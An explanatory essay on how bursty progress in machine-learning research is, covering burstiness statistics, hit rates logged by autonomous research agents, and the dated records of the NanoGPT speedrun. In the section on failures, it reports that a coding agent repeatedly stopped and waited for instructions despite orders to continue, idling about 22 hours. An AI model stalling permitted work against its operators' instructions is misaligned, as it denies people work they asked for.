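# Bursty progress in machine learning research and what it means for forecasting AI capabilities

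## What bursty progress means and how it is measured

Progress in machine learning research comes largely from experiments. Researchers change how they build or train an AI model, check whether the result is better, and keep the change if it is. Many changes don't help. Progress is bursty when the helpful changes cluster more strongly than they would at a constant success rate, with long gaps between clusters. Earthquakes, emails and Wikipedia edits are bursty in the same sense, and most tools for measuring burstiness come from studies of data like these.

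Two research teams could each have twelve successes a year on different schedules. The even team has one every month, while the clustered team has six in March and six in September. A forecaster who predicts three successes over the next three months will always be right about the even team. For the clustered team, three is the correct average, but any three consecutive calendar months contain six successes half the time and none the other half. An observer who saw only March might project 72 successes a year, and one who watched only from October to February would probably conclude that the team had stopped making progress.

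The questions for real AI research are whether advances cluster more than they would by chance, what causes any extra clustering, and how much of the clustering shows up in the measured capabilities of AI systems, which most forecasts try to predict.

### Training, validation loss and benchmarks

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training means showing the model examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large and varied body of data over weeks or months, from post-training, which refines the model for particular uses. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers can't try every idea at that size, so they test most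 ideas on much smaller models first.

Researchers need a score to tell whether a change helped. The loss measures how far off a model's predictions are, and the validation loss is the loss on data kept out of training, so that the model can't do well by memorising. A lower loss is better. For models of text, a common unit is bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character of English. At one bit per byte, the model gives the correct next byte a probability of about one half, taking the geometric mean over the text, and at two bits per byte, about one quarter.

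Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, runs the whole cycle on a small scale. An AI agent edits a training script, trains a model for a fixed time (typically five minutes) and checks the validation loss. If the loss improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it undoes the edit and tries something else. VentureBeat reports that one overnight run completed 126 experiments. The set-up is deliberately simple. Fortune (2026) describes it as one file that the agent may change, one metric to improve, and one time limit for every experiment.

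A benchmark is a test for comparing models. It combines a set of tasks, a dataset and a metric that usually reduces performance to a single number, and the model with the best number is generally considered the state of the art, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) explains. Most outsiders follow AI progress through benchmarks, but gains in experiments are only loosely related to gains in benchmark scores. A lower validation loss may raise the score a lot or hardly at all. A developer may also put months of small improvements into one new model, so that steady research appears as a jump in the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of an "evaluation gap", because results in controlled tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

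### Whose successes, and on which clock

Successes can cluster at three levels. For single experiments, the data are a sequence of attempts, each of which either works or doesn't. For a team, they are the improvements it finds over weeks and months. For the whole field, they are all published methods and benchmark records.

Burstiness at one of these levels is little guide by itself to burstiness at the next. Suppose two teams each have successes in only two months of the year, six in each month. If one team's successes come in March and September and the other's in June and December, every three-month period contains exactly six successes, and the pair's combined output looks regular. If both teams peak in March and September, a three-month period contains either twelve successes or none. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) describes the same choice of level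 for communication data, where one can follow a single pair of people, one person with all their contacts, or the entire network. Each person's pattern combines the patterns of their communication with each contact.

Burstiness also depends on whether one measures the gaps between successes in days or in attempts, because a gap in the calendar may mean failed work or no work. Suppose the clustered team runs sixty experiments in March and sixty in September, and spends the rest of the year writing papers and waiting for access to chips. In both months, one experiment in ten works. The team's successes are extremely bursty when measured in days but not when measured in attempts, because its success rate is constant. A forecaster would do better to ask when the next sixty experiments will start than whether the team is running out of ideas.

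*Relative clock demonstrates the endogenous heterogeneity of human dynamics* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2011) separates these two explanations by measuring the gap between one person's actions as the number of actions everyone else took in the meantime. This activity clock runs fast at noon and slow at night. In a simulation where people acted at random but the world had busy and quiet hours, the ordinary clock showed far more long gaps than a constant average rate would produce. The excess disappeared on the activity clock. In real records of web searches, bookmarks, text messages and Twitter posts, the long gaps remained even on the activity clock. Uneven overall activity can therefore make behavior look bursty, but it did not account for the burstiness in those records.

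In research, the natural way to measure time by activity is to count attempts. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, do this for 6.8 million solutions to some 6,700 tasks, including 385 AI tasks with 10,439 competing algorithms. An attempt sets a record if it beats every earlier attempt at the same task, and the waiting time is the number of further attempts until the next record. These waiting times are very uneven. For the field as a whole, the count is incomplete, because the AI data come from a website that collected published results and so leave out failed ideas that went unpublished. Autoresearch hardly has this problem. The program runs experiments one after another, and each takes about the same time, so counting attempts is nearly the same as counting hours.

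### How much clustering chance produces

The standard baseline for burstiness is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the average number of events in a period is λ, the probability of exactly k events is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. The gaps between events follow an exponential distribution, so if the average gap is m, the probability that a gap lasts longer than t is e^(−t/m). Short gaps are the most common, and longer ones are increasingly rare. The process is also memoryless, which means that a long wait does not change the probability that an event will happen soon.

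People tend to underestimate how uneven random successes look when the average rate is constant. If a team's successes arrive as a Poisson process averaging one a month, a typical year will have four or five months with no success and about one month with three or more. A fifth of the gaps between successes will be shorter than a week, while the longest of twelve gaps will last about three months on average. Nothing about the team changes during the year, but its members would surely still attribute the good and bad months to events such as a new colleague's arrival or a reorganisation.

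The classic demonstration that random events can look clustered comes from the Second World War, when many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the hits from 537 bombs. Under a Poisson process, the expected counts were 227 squares with no hits and 211 with one. Clarke found 229 and 211. If the bombs had been falling at random, the fit would have been worse than this 88 percent of the time. William Feller later used the same numbers in a textbook passage, *Observations Fitting the Poisson Distribution*, commenting that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster."

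Clarke's data fit well partly because he had chosen an area where the density of hits was close to constant. Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, rebuilt the data from wartime damage maps and got an equally good fit for a similar rectangle. They also scattered 1,000 circles across a wider part of London, including the north, where fewer bombs fell. Of these circles, 496 had no hits against a predicted 467, and 13 had four hits against a predicted six or seven. The excess is modest, and their statistical test gave quite different answers for different sets of circles, but it is in the expected direction. When the underlying rate varies, there are more empty areas and more crowded ones than a constant rate would predict, even though no bomb affects where the next one lands. A research team whose hit rate rises and falls with its computing budget would show the same pattern,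 even if no success led to another.

### Two measures and their limits

The most widely used number is the burstiness parameter, which Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, credit to the physicists Kwang-Il Goh and Albert-László Barabási. With m for the mean of the gaps and s for their standard deviation,

B = (s − m)/(s + m).

If all gaps are equal, s is 0 and B is −1. In a Poisson process, s equals m, so B is 0. B approaches 1 as clustering becomes extreme.

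For example, a hypothetical team has a success on day 0 and eight more after gaps of 2, 1, 3, 2, 41, 1, 2 and 4 days. The gaps add up to 56 days, so the mean is m = 7 days. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1,328. Dividing by eight gives 166, and the square root gives a standard deviation of s ≈ 12.9 days. So B = (12.9 − 7)/(12.9 + 7) ≈ 0.30.

That is stronger burstiness than it may appear, because B has a lower maximum when there are few gaps. Kim and Jo showed that for n gaps s can never exceed m√(n − 1), so with eight gaps B can't get above about 0.45, however extreme the clustering. Their corrected version rescales B so that its maximum is 1 for any number of gaps, and it gives this team about 0.64. If the seven successes between the first and the last had fallen at random over the 56 days, the chance of at least one gap of 41 days or more would be about one in 1,300.

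The other measure starts from counts. One divides the time into equal periods, counts the successes in each, and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. A Poisson process gives a ratio of about 1. A ratio clearly above 1 is overdispersion. Clarke's squares give 1.04, and the wider sample of Shaw and Shaw gives 1.14. The invented team's eight later successes fall on days 2, 3, 6, 8, 49, 50, 52 and 56, and the result depends heavily on the length of the period:

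| Length of period | Successes in each period | Mean | Variance | Variance divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two weeks | 4, 0, 0, 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Four weeks | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The team looks perfectly regular when counted in four-week periods. Both the 2 and the 0 are correct, since the team in this record is steady for someone who only cares about four-week totals, though two periods are far too few to rely on. For forecasting, the sensible period is the one the forecast covers.

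Another limitation of B is that it depends only on the lengths of the gaps, not their order, so shuffling the eight gaps would leave it at 0.30. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, therefore treat memory, the tendency of short gaps to follow short ones and long gaps to follow long ones, as a separate source of bursts. In their data, earthquakes had both uneven gaps and memory, while human activities such as email and library visits had very uneven gaps but little memory. Karsai and Jo give the extreme case of a Wikipedia editor with about 1.1 million edits, whose B is 0.91 but whose memory coefficient (the correlation between each gap and the next) is only 0.02. Memory is more useful to a forecaster than unevenness because, when it is present, a short last gap is a reason to expect another short one.

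*Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (Stadlan, Birkett and Rife, 2026) points out that there is no agreed standard measure of burstiness. It shows that B can be negative even for some distributions with more very long gaps than a Poisson process would have, and that B can be unreliable even with thousands of observations. The paper's alternative compares how far the 99th and 75th percentiles of the gaps lie from the median. This is an improvement for large datasets, but a research contest with a few dozen records has too few gaps to estimate the 99th percentile well. For most evidence about AI research, a low B is therefore weak grounds for ruling out bursts.

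### Frequent successes and large ones

Everything so far concerns when successes happen, but their sizes can also vary. Two fields might each find one new method a month that cuts the computation needed to train a model to a given validation loss. In the first field, every method cuts the computation by 5 percent. In the second, eleven methods cut it by 1 percent each and one cuts it by 40 percent. After a year, both fields need about 54 percent of the computation they started with, and both have a B of −1 because their successes come at regular intervals. But a three-month forecast is easy in the first field, where every quarter brings a saving of 14 percent, and harder in the second, where three quarters bring savings of about 3 percent each and the remaining one brings 41 percent.

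Counts of records don't show this difference. Yin and Wang count every record equally, however much it beats the old best, though their model of why records cluster does separate radical innovations, which start from an entirely new solution, from incremental ones, which improve one part of the current best. The cut-off for success also matters. If gains below 5 percent are ignored, the field with the one big method has a single success in the year and no gaps between successes to measure.

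Progress in a field can be bursty in timing, in size, or in both. The combination is hardest to forecast. If other advances tend to follow soon after a large one, forecasters who estimate the number of advances and their typical size separately, then multiply the two, will underestimate how much progress can happen in a single quarter and how often almost none will.

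## How often experiments fail, according to research logs

Papers mostly describe what worked, so estimating the hit rate (the share of attempts that yield an improvement worth keeping) requires logs that include failures. Human researchers rarely publish such logs, but AI agents that run experiments unattended can record every attempt, and several groups have released results from such agents since early 2026. These experiments involve small models and narrow problems, so the results apply most directly to single experiments and are much weaker evidence about whole teams or the field.

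### Twenty improvements in 700 experiments

The best-known example is autoresearch. Kahn (*'The Karpathy Loop'*, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training, a hit rate of about 3 percent. When Karpathy made the same changes to a larger model, it trained 11 percent faster.

The agent keeps an edit only if it lowers the validation loss after five minutes of training, and each new experiment builds on the edits kept so far. A person writes the instructions in a text file. The agent may change anything in a training script of about 630 lines, which contains the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the training loop, but it may not change the code that measures the loss. According to Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about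 a hundred a night.

*Negative Result Repository*, a blog post about how little is recorded when an experiment fails, reports that 18 of 21 experiments failed in the blogger's own session. For each failed experiment, the log keeps only an identifier, a score, a status such as "discard" or "crash", and one sentence on what the agent changed.

The agent kept a larger share of its changes in two of Karpathy's other sessions. According to Tan, it kept 15 of 83 (18 percent) in one and 29 of 276 (11 percent) in the other. The chart for the shorter session lists the unmodified script among the 15, so the true number may be 14. Most of the kept changes named in that chart are new values for existing settings. For example, the agent halved the batch size (the amount of data the model processes before each update of its weights) and raised some of the learning rates, which control how large the updates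 are.

These totals don't show whether the successes came in clusters. Before looking at logs that record some of the order of results, it helps to know how long a run of failures chance alone would produce.

### Dry spells at a constant hit rate

If every experiment had the same 1-in-35 chance of success, regardless of earlier results, the average wait for a success would be 35 experiments. The chance that the next 100 would all fail would be (34/35)¹⁰⁰, or about 5.5 percent. Someone who started watching at an arbitrary moment and saw 100 straight failures might well conclude that the agent had run out of good ideas.

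But a dry spell can start at many points in a log of 700 experiments. Twenty successes divide the 680 failures into 21 stretches, which average about 32 failures each. If the successes fall at random, the longest stretch is on average about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/21 ≈ 3.6 times as long as the mean, or roughly 120 failures. There is a 70 percent chance that the log contains at least one stretch of 100 or more. A dry spell would be suspicious only if it lasted about 180 experiments or more, a length that fewer than one random log in twenty would reach.

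An agent that runs twelve experiments an hour takes ten hours to fail 120 times, so it can work all night without a success even though neither it nor its task has changed. A student who runs one experiment a day would take four months to fail that many times.

The numbers depend heavily on the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Average wait | Chance that the next 100 attempts all fail | Average longest dry spell in 700 attempts |
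|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.003% | 45 |
| 1 in 35 | 35 | 5.5% | 120 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 37% | 235 |

A long run of experiments without a success is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong, unless we know the success rate fairly well and have reason to think it was constant.

### Successes thin out during a search

In practice the hit rate usually isn't constant. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve public training scripts for three tasks. The longest search had 900 trials on Parameter Golf, where the goal is to get the lowest validation loss from a model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in at most ten minutes on eight chips. The agents kept 16 of the first 200 changes but only 20 of the next 700. If the hit rate were constant, 16 or more of the 36 successes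 would fall in the first 200 trials in only about one in 500 searches.

The gains shrank even faster than the hit rate. The first 200 trials lowered the loss from 1.0810 to 1.0731 bits per byte, about 90 percent of the total improvement. The next 700 lowered it only to 1.0722.

*Rehearse* (2026) gives similar figures for the logs of AutoSOTA, another set of automated searches. In the first two rounds, 70 percent of the proposed changes helped, and those raised the score by an average of 3.6 percent each. From the sixth round on, 43 percent helped, by an average of 0.3 percent. If failures count as zero because the agent undoes them, the average gain per proposal fell from about 2.5 percent to 0.13 percent. Most of that twentyfold drop comes from the smaller size of the successes, since the success rate fell by less than half.

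The pattern also appears when an agent runs many experiments at once. SkyPilot, a software project for running jobs on cloud computers, gave an agent 16 chips for eight hours to work on Karpathy's script. The agent submitted about 910 experiments. The first 200 lowered the loss by 0.022, about three quarters of the total gain. The next 220 lowered it by 0.004, mainly because the agent tried a wider model. The last 210 barely lowered it.

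The small gains in between are doubtful. The faster of two chip types fit more training into five minutes, which alone lowered the loss by about 0.005. The entire gain reported for experiments 420 to 700 was only 0.003, and at least part of it came from the faster chips.

The decline occurs partly because agents try the obvious changes first, and partly because each success lowers the loss that the next change must beat. Luck also contributes, because the same script gives slightly different losses when it starts from a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Suppose none of 700 changes had any effect, and the agent ran each one once and kept it whenever the loss was the lowest yet. The agent would still keep about six changes on average, three of them in the first 30 experiments. Luck could explain several of Karpathy's 20 improvements, but not all of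 them, since together they also sped up a larger model.

A log can have many successes at the start and long gaps between them at the end without any success making another more likely. Such a log may have a burstiness parameter well above zero, but this doesn't mean that a new burst is due. The recent success rate is more useful for forecasting. Parameter Golf had four successes per 100 trials across all 900 trials, but fewer than three per 100 in the last 700.

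Some searches do recover after a plateau. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image-recognition model over ten weeks, running about 100 experiments one at a time. It made rapid gains early, stalled for several dozen ideas, and then began to improve the model again. A single early idea accounted for about 80 percent of the accuracy gained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

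The recovery came after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers. At the same time, they changed its instructions, requiring it to base its ideas on the literature and allowing it to edit the code more freely, so we can't tell from the log which change mattered. Safdar and Saadeldin expect the same three stages in comparable searches, but so far they have data from only this one.

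### Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs

A much larger log comes from the AI company Prime Intellect, which entered two coding agents in a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible. A step is one update of the weights. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate and the starting weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took 2,950. The human baseline was 2,990.

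The work had four phases. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the public archive of the logs, gives the number of runs in each:

| Phase | Claude Code: runs | Claude Code: best result | Codex: runs | Codex: best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 605 | 3,100 steps | 2,165 | 3,205 steps |
| New ideas only | 81 | no improvement | 254 | no improvement |
| Second search | 459 | 3,040 steps | 2,729 | 3,037 steps |
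| Third search | 1,059 | 2,930 steps | 3,076 | 2,950 steps |

Codex made almost four times as many runs as Claude Code but ended slightly behind. In the first search, Codex had reached only 3,296 steps before the two agents exchanged notes on their most promising directions. The number of runs was a poor guide to progress, even for two agents working on the same problem under the same rules.

In the second phase, every idea had to pass a check that it was more than a known method or a new setting for one. Neither agent improved on the baseline, but the phase had only 335 runs, about 3 percent of the total, which may be too few to show that the agents couldn't invent anything useful. If one run in 35 normally gave a record, as in autoresearch, the chance of 335 straight failures would be less than one in 10,000. If one in 500 did, the chance would be about one half. Records in this contest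 are probably much rarer than in autoresearch, since each has to pass a statistical test and one idea may take several runs.

Outside ideas were important to the later gains. Both of the best recipes used Contra-Muon, a human contestant's published modification of the contest's standard optimizer. Claude Code picked up Contra-Muon only because the agent stopped working and staff had to restart it, after which it downloaded recent entries. Neither agent reliably checked for new entries during a search. By the third search, people had overtaken the agents. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), an engineer at the company, explains that the team restarted the agents with the latest human records shortly before publication, and that the agents then retook the lead.

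A follow-up in August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, makes the agents look less dependent. It reports 153 attempts at the same contest by 18 models without internet access, each a search that could last for days. Anthropic's Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, against a human record of 2,600. GPT-5.5, one of the two models from May, got only to 3,234. Newer models could evidently make a lot of progress without new ideas from people, although they had learned from the published literature during training. The successful methods all resembled existing ones, and none of the 153 searches produced a fundamentally new method. This is much better evidence of a lack of novelty than the 335 runs in May.

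Fable 5 made about half of its progress on the first day, and the rest took more than a week. In Bakouch's earlier comparison, Claude improved gradually, while Moonshot's Kimi improved in steps and had a breakthrough on the fourth day that put it ahead of Codex. Each result comes from a single search, and two searches by the same model can differ a lot, so these results can't establish that one model is generally burstier than another.

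### Crashes, bugs and bad ideas

A logged failure may mean that the idea was bad, that the agent tested it badly, or that the experiment never worked. The proportions vary widely. Of the 1,197 trials in the main searches by Ning and colleagues, 45 gave improvements and 592 gave valid results that were no better. The other 560, nearly half, crashed, exceeded a limit on time or size, or missed a required accuracy. The success rate was 3.8 percent of all trials and 7.1 percent of valid ones, and only the second figure measures how good the ideas were.

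The rate also depends on the point at which an attempt is logged. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent worked on systems for games in which individual and common interests conflict. It kept 47 changes and discarded 46, an apparent hit rate of 51 percent. None of the discards was a crash. When generated code failed its checks, the system sent back the error message and had the code rewritten within the same attempt. The searches were also short, with about eight attempts each, so the log covers only the early period, when successes tend to be frequent.

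Bugs are harder to recognise than crashes because a faulty experiment can finish and return a plausible score. In the August tests, Prime Intellect found that weaker models treated their own coding errors as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful method, row normalization, because of bugs in how it scaled the numbers.

Kimi K3 was more careful with an optimizer called SOAP. SOAP's first test gave a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the usual optimizer. The agent reproduced the bug on a small artificial problem and fixed it, which lowered the loss to 3.57. The bug had caused about four fifths of SOAP's apparent disadvantage, but SOAP still did worse than the usual optimizer, and the agent rejected it.

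Even that wouldn't settle the matter for SOAP in general. In May, Prime Intellect had cited it as an example of a method the agents dropped too early in the first search. The agents often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, which can make a good method look bad. By the third search, both of the best recipes used SOAP for part of the model.

A change that does nothing in one recipe may help once other parts of the recipe are different. In August, Opus 5 retested a setting it had already tried to tune, this time with a newer recipe, and set a record. After Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together. One late retest saved 31 steps. A success may therefore make some earlier failures worth retrying, which would make the next attempts more likely to succeed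 than the long-run average suggests.

Noise can produce both false successes and false failures. To claim a record in the August tests, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and get the average loss below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the target of 3.28. A recipe that was not quite good enough would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. But an agent could still discard a real improvement after one unlucky run. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three seeds and kept track of small gains that didn't pass the test on their own.

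Other failures in May came from trying similar changes for too long. Codex could spend hours varying the same few settings. Both agents tended to add components and seldom checked whether the old ones still helped. Only about 5 percent of the runs tested removing a component, but one thorough round of these tests cut Claude Code's best result by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human baseline.

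Some of the dry time passed without any experiments because Claude Code repeatedly concluded that it had run out of options and waited for instructions, despite orders to continue. These waits totaled about 22 hours during the first search. One wait lasted two and a half hours, until someone told it to keep going. Such waits lengthen the gaps between records when measured in hours, but not when measured in attempts.

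A failed attempt can still help the next one if the agent remembers it. Ning and colleagues tested this by running 200 Parameter Golf trials in which the agents could not see the results of earlier trials. These agents found three improvements, compared with 16 in the first 200 trials of the main search. Each kind of search was run only once, but the difference is too large to explain by chance if both had the same success rate. The difference also means that trials in the main search were not independent, although the constant-rate calculation assumes they were.

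### Selective publication, short training and narrow searches

Published hit rates are probably too high, because people have more reason to share a search that worked. Kahn mentions that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, posted about an overnight autoresearch session with 37 experiments and a 19 percent gain. At a hit rate of 1 in 35, about a third of sessions that long would find no improvement, and few people would post about those.

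Selection also affects the carefully documented tests. For most models in August, Prime Intellect started at least three searches, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one. At that point, two searches by the same model typically differed by 54 steps. The published results are therefore closer to a model's best result from a few tries than to the result of a single search.

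Short training runs can also change which ideas count as successes. In SkyPilot's search, models with ten or more layers all crashed or did worse, because they couldn't complete enough steps in five minutes. Some of them might have won with a longer limit. The faster chips completed about 9 percent more steps, which was enough to reverse the ranking of two learning-rate schedules. Karpathy's 20 changes did carry over to a larger model, but that model was still far smaller than the leading ones. Bakouch notes that people often say methods from the speedrun contests fail at large scale.

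Critics quoted by Kahn objected that autoresearch had mostly rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods for automatically choosing a model's design and settings. Karpathy replied that the older systems were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The agents are free to try new designs, but much of what they try is tuning, and we can learn little from a hit rate for tuning about how often attempts at new methods succeed. Using a strict count, Ning and colleagues classed 157 of their 1,197 trials, or 13 percent, as changes to a model's architecture, though they consider this a lower bound on the share that went beyond adjusting numbers.

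It is also unclear how human researchers would compare. Karpathy's nanochat, the language-model project from which autoresearch grew, has a development log that includes failures. Wang (2026) cites two entries about the values a model has before training. One method, orthogonal initialisation, didn't help. In the other entry, some connections between layers worked better when they started at small positive values instead of zero. Notes like these can save other people from repeating a failed idea, but they don't record how many attempts went into each conclusion, so they don't provide a success rate to compare with the agents' 3 percent.

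## The dated records of the NanoGPT training contest

Human researchers have left a much better record of their successes in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Prime Intellect's agents entered a side track that is scored on the number of training steps. The main track is scored on training time, and its dated records go back to May 2024.

The task is to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a geometric-mean probability of about 1 in 27. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was the starting point and took 45 minutes to train. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 77 records by 36 contributors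 from May 2024 to March 2026. The records cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) contains the contest's rules and table of records. Entrants may change almost anything except the data. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must train the model enough times to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that its average loss meets the target. The rules waive this test for entries that only make the code run faster, without changing the model or how it learns. An earlier version of the rules, from February 2025, had no such waiver.

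The waiver let through some entries that slightly missed the target. Records 22 to 25, from May to July 2025, skipped the test. A contestant later found that records 23 and 24 had an average loss of 3.281, and records 22 and 25 probably did too. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, had changed some numerical constants while re-timing record 21 and thinks this caused the misses. Undoing the change would probably make all four entries valid, so Jordan let them stand.

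### Forty gaps in 514 days

The first 41 entries run from Karpathy's baseline on 28 May 2024 to record 41 on 24 October 2025. The 40 gaps between them, in days, are 9, 120, 7, 3, 4, 0, 16, 3, 2, 2, 9, 5, 10, 4, 2, 7, 18, 9, 3, 10, 118, 1, 5, 44, 0, 5, 36, 11, 2, 5, 1, 4, 3, 3, 2, 4, 2, 1, 4 and 20. Half of the gaps last four days or less, and the two longest account for 46 percent of the total time.

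The gaps add up to 514 days, so the mean is m = 514/40 = 12.85 days. Their squares add up to 33,450, or 836.25 per gap. Subtracting the square of the mean, 165.12, leaves a variance of 671.13 and a standard deviation of s ≈ 25.9 days. The burstiness parameter is therefore

B = (25.9 − 12.85)/(25.9 + 12.85) ≈ 0.34.

Kim and Jo's correction for the number of gaps raises it to 0.44.

In a Poisson process with the same mean gap of 12.85 days, the probability that a given gap lasts at least 118 days is e^(−118/12.85), or about 1 in 9,700. The chance of at least one such gap among 40 is about 0.4 percent, and the chance of two is about 1 in 120,000.

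The clustering does not depend on the 120-day gap, which is open to objection because the contest had barely begun. Only Jordan had improved on the baseline by then, and a summer without a record from one person is weak evidence of a lull in the field. Starting at record 3 excludes that gap and gives a B of 0.33, and the chance of a 118-day gap falls to about 0.03 percent because the average gap is shorter. The clustering does not depend on the four doubtful records either. Without them, the second long gap would last 168 days and B for the whole period would rise to 0.39.

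Counts per quarter show what this would have meant for a forecaster:

| Quarter | Records | Best time at start (minutes) | Best time at end (minutes) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 0 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0% |
| October–December 2024 | 15 | 31.4 | 3.57 | 89% |
| January–March 2025 | 4 | 3.57 | 2.93 | 18% |
| April–June 2025 | 3 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2% |
| July–September 2025 | 15 | 2.97 | 2.45 | 17% |

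The contestants averaged a little over seven records a quarter, but no quarter came close to seven. The variance of the counts is 5.4 times their mean, whereas the two would be about equal for a Poisson process. Two quarters had 15 records each, but the contestants made training almost nine times as fast in the first and about 1.2 times as fast in the second. Someone who had correctly predicted the number of records would therefore have known very little about the size of the improvement.

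The starting time for April to June 2025 is higher than the previous quarter's final time because the organisers changed the timing rules and updated the software. These changes raised record 21 from 2.93 to 3.01 minutes. Records 22, 23 and 24 were slower than 2.93 minutes, so they count as records only under the new conditions.

### Muon and the first burst

The first burst began on 4 October 2024 with record 3, in which Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced an optimizer called Muon. An optimizer computes an update matrix G for each weight matrix in the model. G can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and S contains the singular values, which are the sizes of the update in those directions. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, so that the update is about equally large in every direction.

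Computing U and V exactly would have been too slow. Muon instead scales G down so that no singular value exceeds 1, then applies a polynomial five times. Each time, a singular value x becomes

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

A value of 0.1, for example, becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The values never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan and Bernstein found that this hardly matters as long as the final values are between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon needs about a third less training data to reach the same loss and adds less than 2 percent to the running time.

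Much of the work behind Muon took place outside the contest. Several of its design choices came from experiments in an earlier speed contest on CIFAR-10, an image dataset. The idea to use this kind of polynomial came from a draft paper by Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, which Bernstein sent to Jordan. The table lists no records from June to October 2024, but research that led to the next record was going on elsewhere.

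Four more records within two weeks cut the time from 24.9 to 12.0 minutes. Two of them improved Muon or its use across the eight chips. A third combined several published changes to the model's design, and the fourth came from upgrading to a new version of PyTorch, the software library the code runs on. In November, a contestant adopted FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for computing attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. This cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, the largest proportional gain in a month.

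By 26 January 2025, contestants had set 19 records in 114 days and made training more than ten times as fast. The records came fairly evenly within this burst, with an average gap of 6.3 days and a standard deviation of 4.8 days, which gives a B of −0.14. The clustering in the contest's full history comes mainly from the contrast between busy and quiet periods. Someone forecasting the next 118 days from the average rate over those 114 days would have expected about 19 more records, but contestants set none until the last day.

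### Six records on another track

The contest's main track had no new records for 118 days, between 26 January and 24 May 2025. In that time, contestants set six records on the second track, which has a larger model of 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92. Five of the six came from people who had already set records on the main track. These people evidently still had ideas and interest, but were working on the larger model.

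Merging the two tracks from 4 October 2024 onward gives 45 gaps with a mean of 8.6 days and a standard deviation of 9.7. B falls from 0.33 to 0.06, close to the value for a Poisson process. The longest gap is 44 days, and a Poisson process would produce one at least that long almost a quarter of the time. Merging two series often makes them look more regular, and this merger was chosen after seeing the dates, so the 0.06 may understate how bursty the records are. But many of the same people contributed to both tracks, which is good evidence that much of the dry spell was due to contributors switching tracks.

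The records still show some clustering. From October 2024 to September 2025, the variance of the monthly counts is 3.2 times the mean on the main track and 2.1 times the mean on both tracks together. If records arrived at a constant rate, counts as uneven as the merged ones would occur less than 1% of the time. The unevenness comes mainly from September 2025, when contestants set 11 records. B doesn't reflect most of this clustering because it doesn't depend on the order of the gaps, and September's short gaps came one after another. The merged period also excludes the 120-day gap of 2024, and including the contest's first months would raise the merged B to 0.26.

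### New contributors in autumn 2025

Contestants made training 15 times as fast in the contest's first eight months, then barely improved it for half a year. By the summer of 2025, some people following the contest thought it had saturated. From 23 August to 4 October, contestants set 13 records on the main track, one every three or four days.

Of the 20 records from May to October 2025, 19 came from people or teams who had never held a main-track record before that period. The exception was Jordan's upgrade of PyTorch. One newcomer set nine of the 20, including six of the 11 in September. This person had a job outside AI and had been working with language models in their free time for about six months. They preferred testing many plausible ideas quickly to trying to predict which would work, and thought the best way to have a good idea was to have 20 bad ones first. That is the closest any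 human contestant has come to giving a hit rate, though it is not a measured one.

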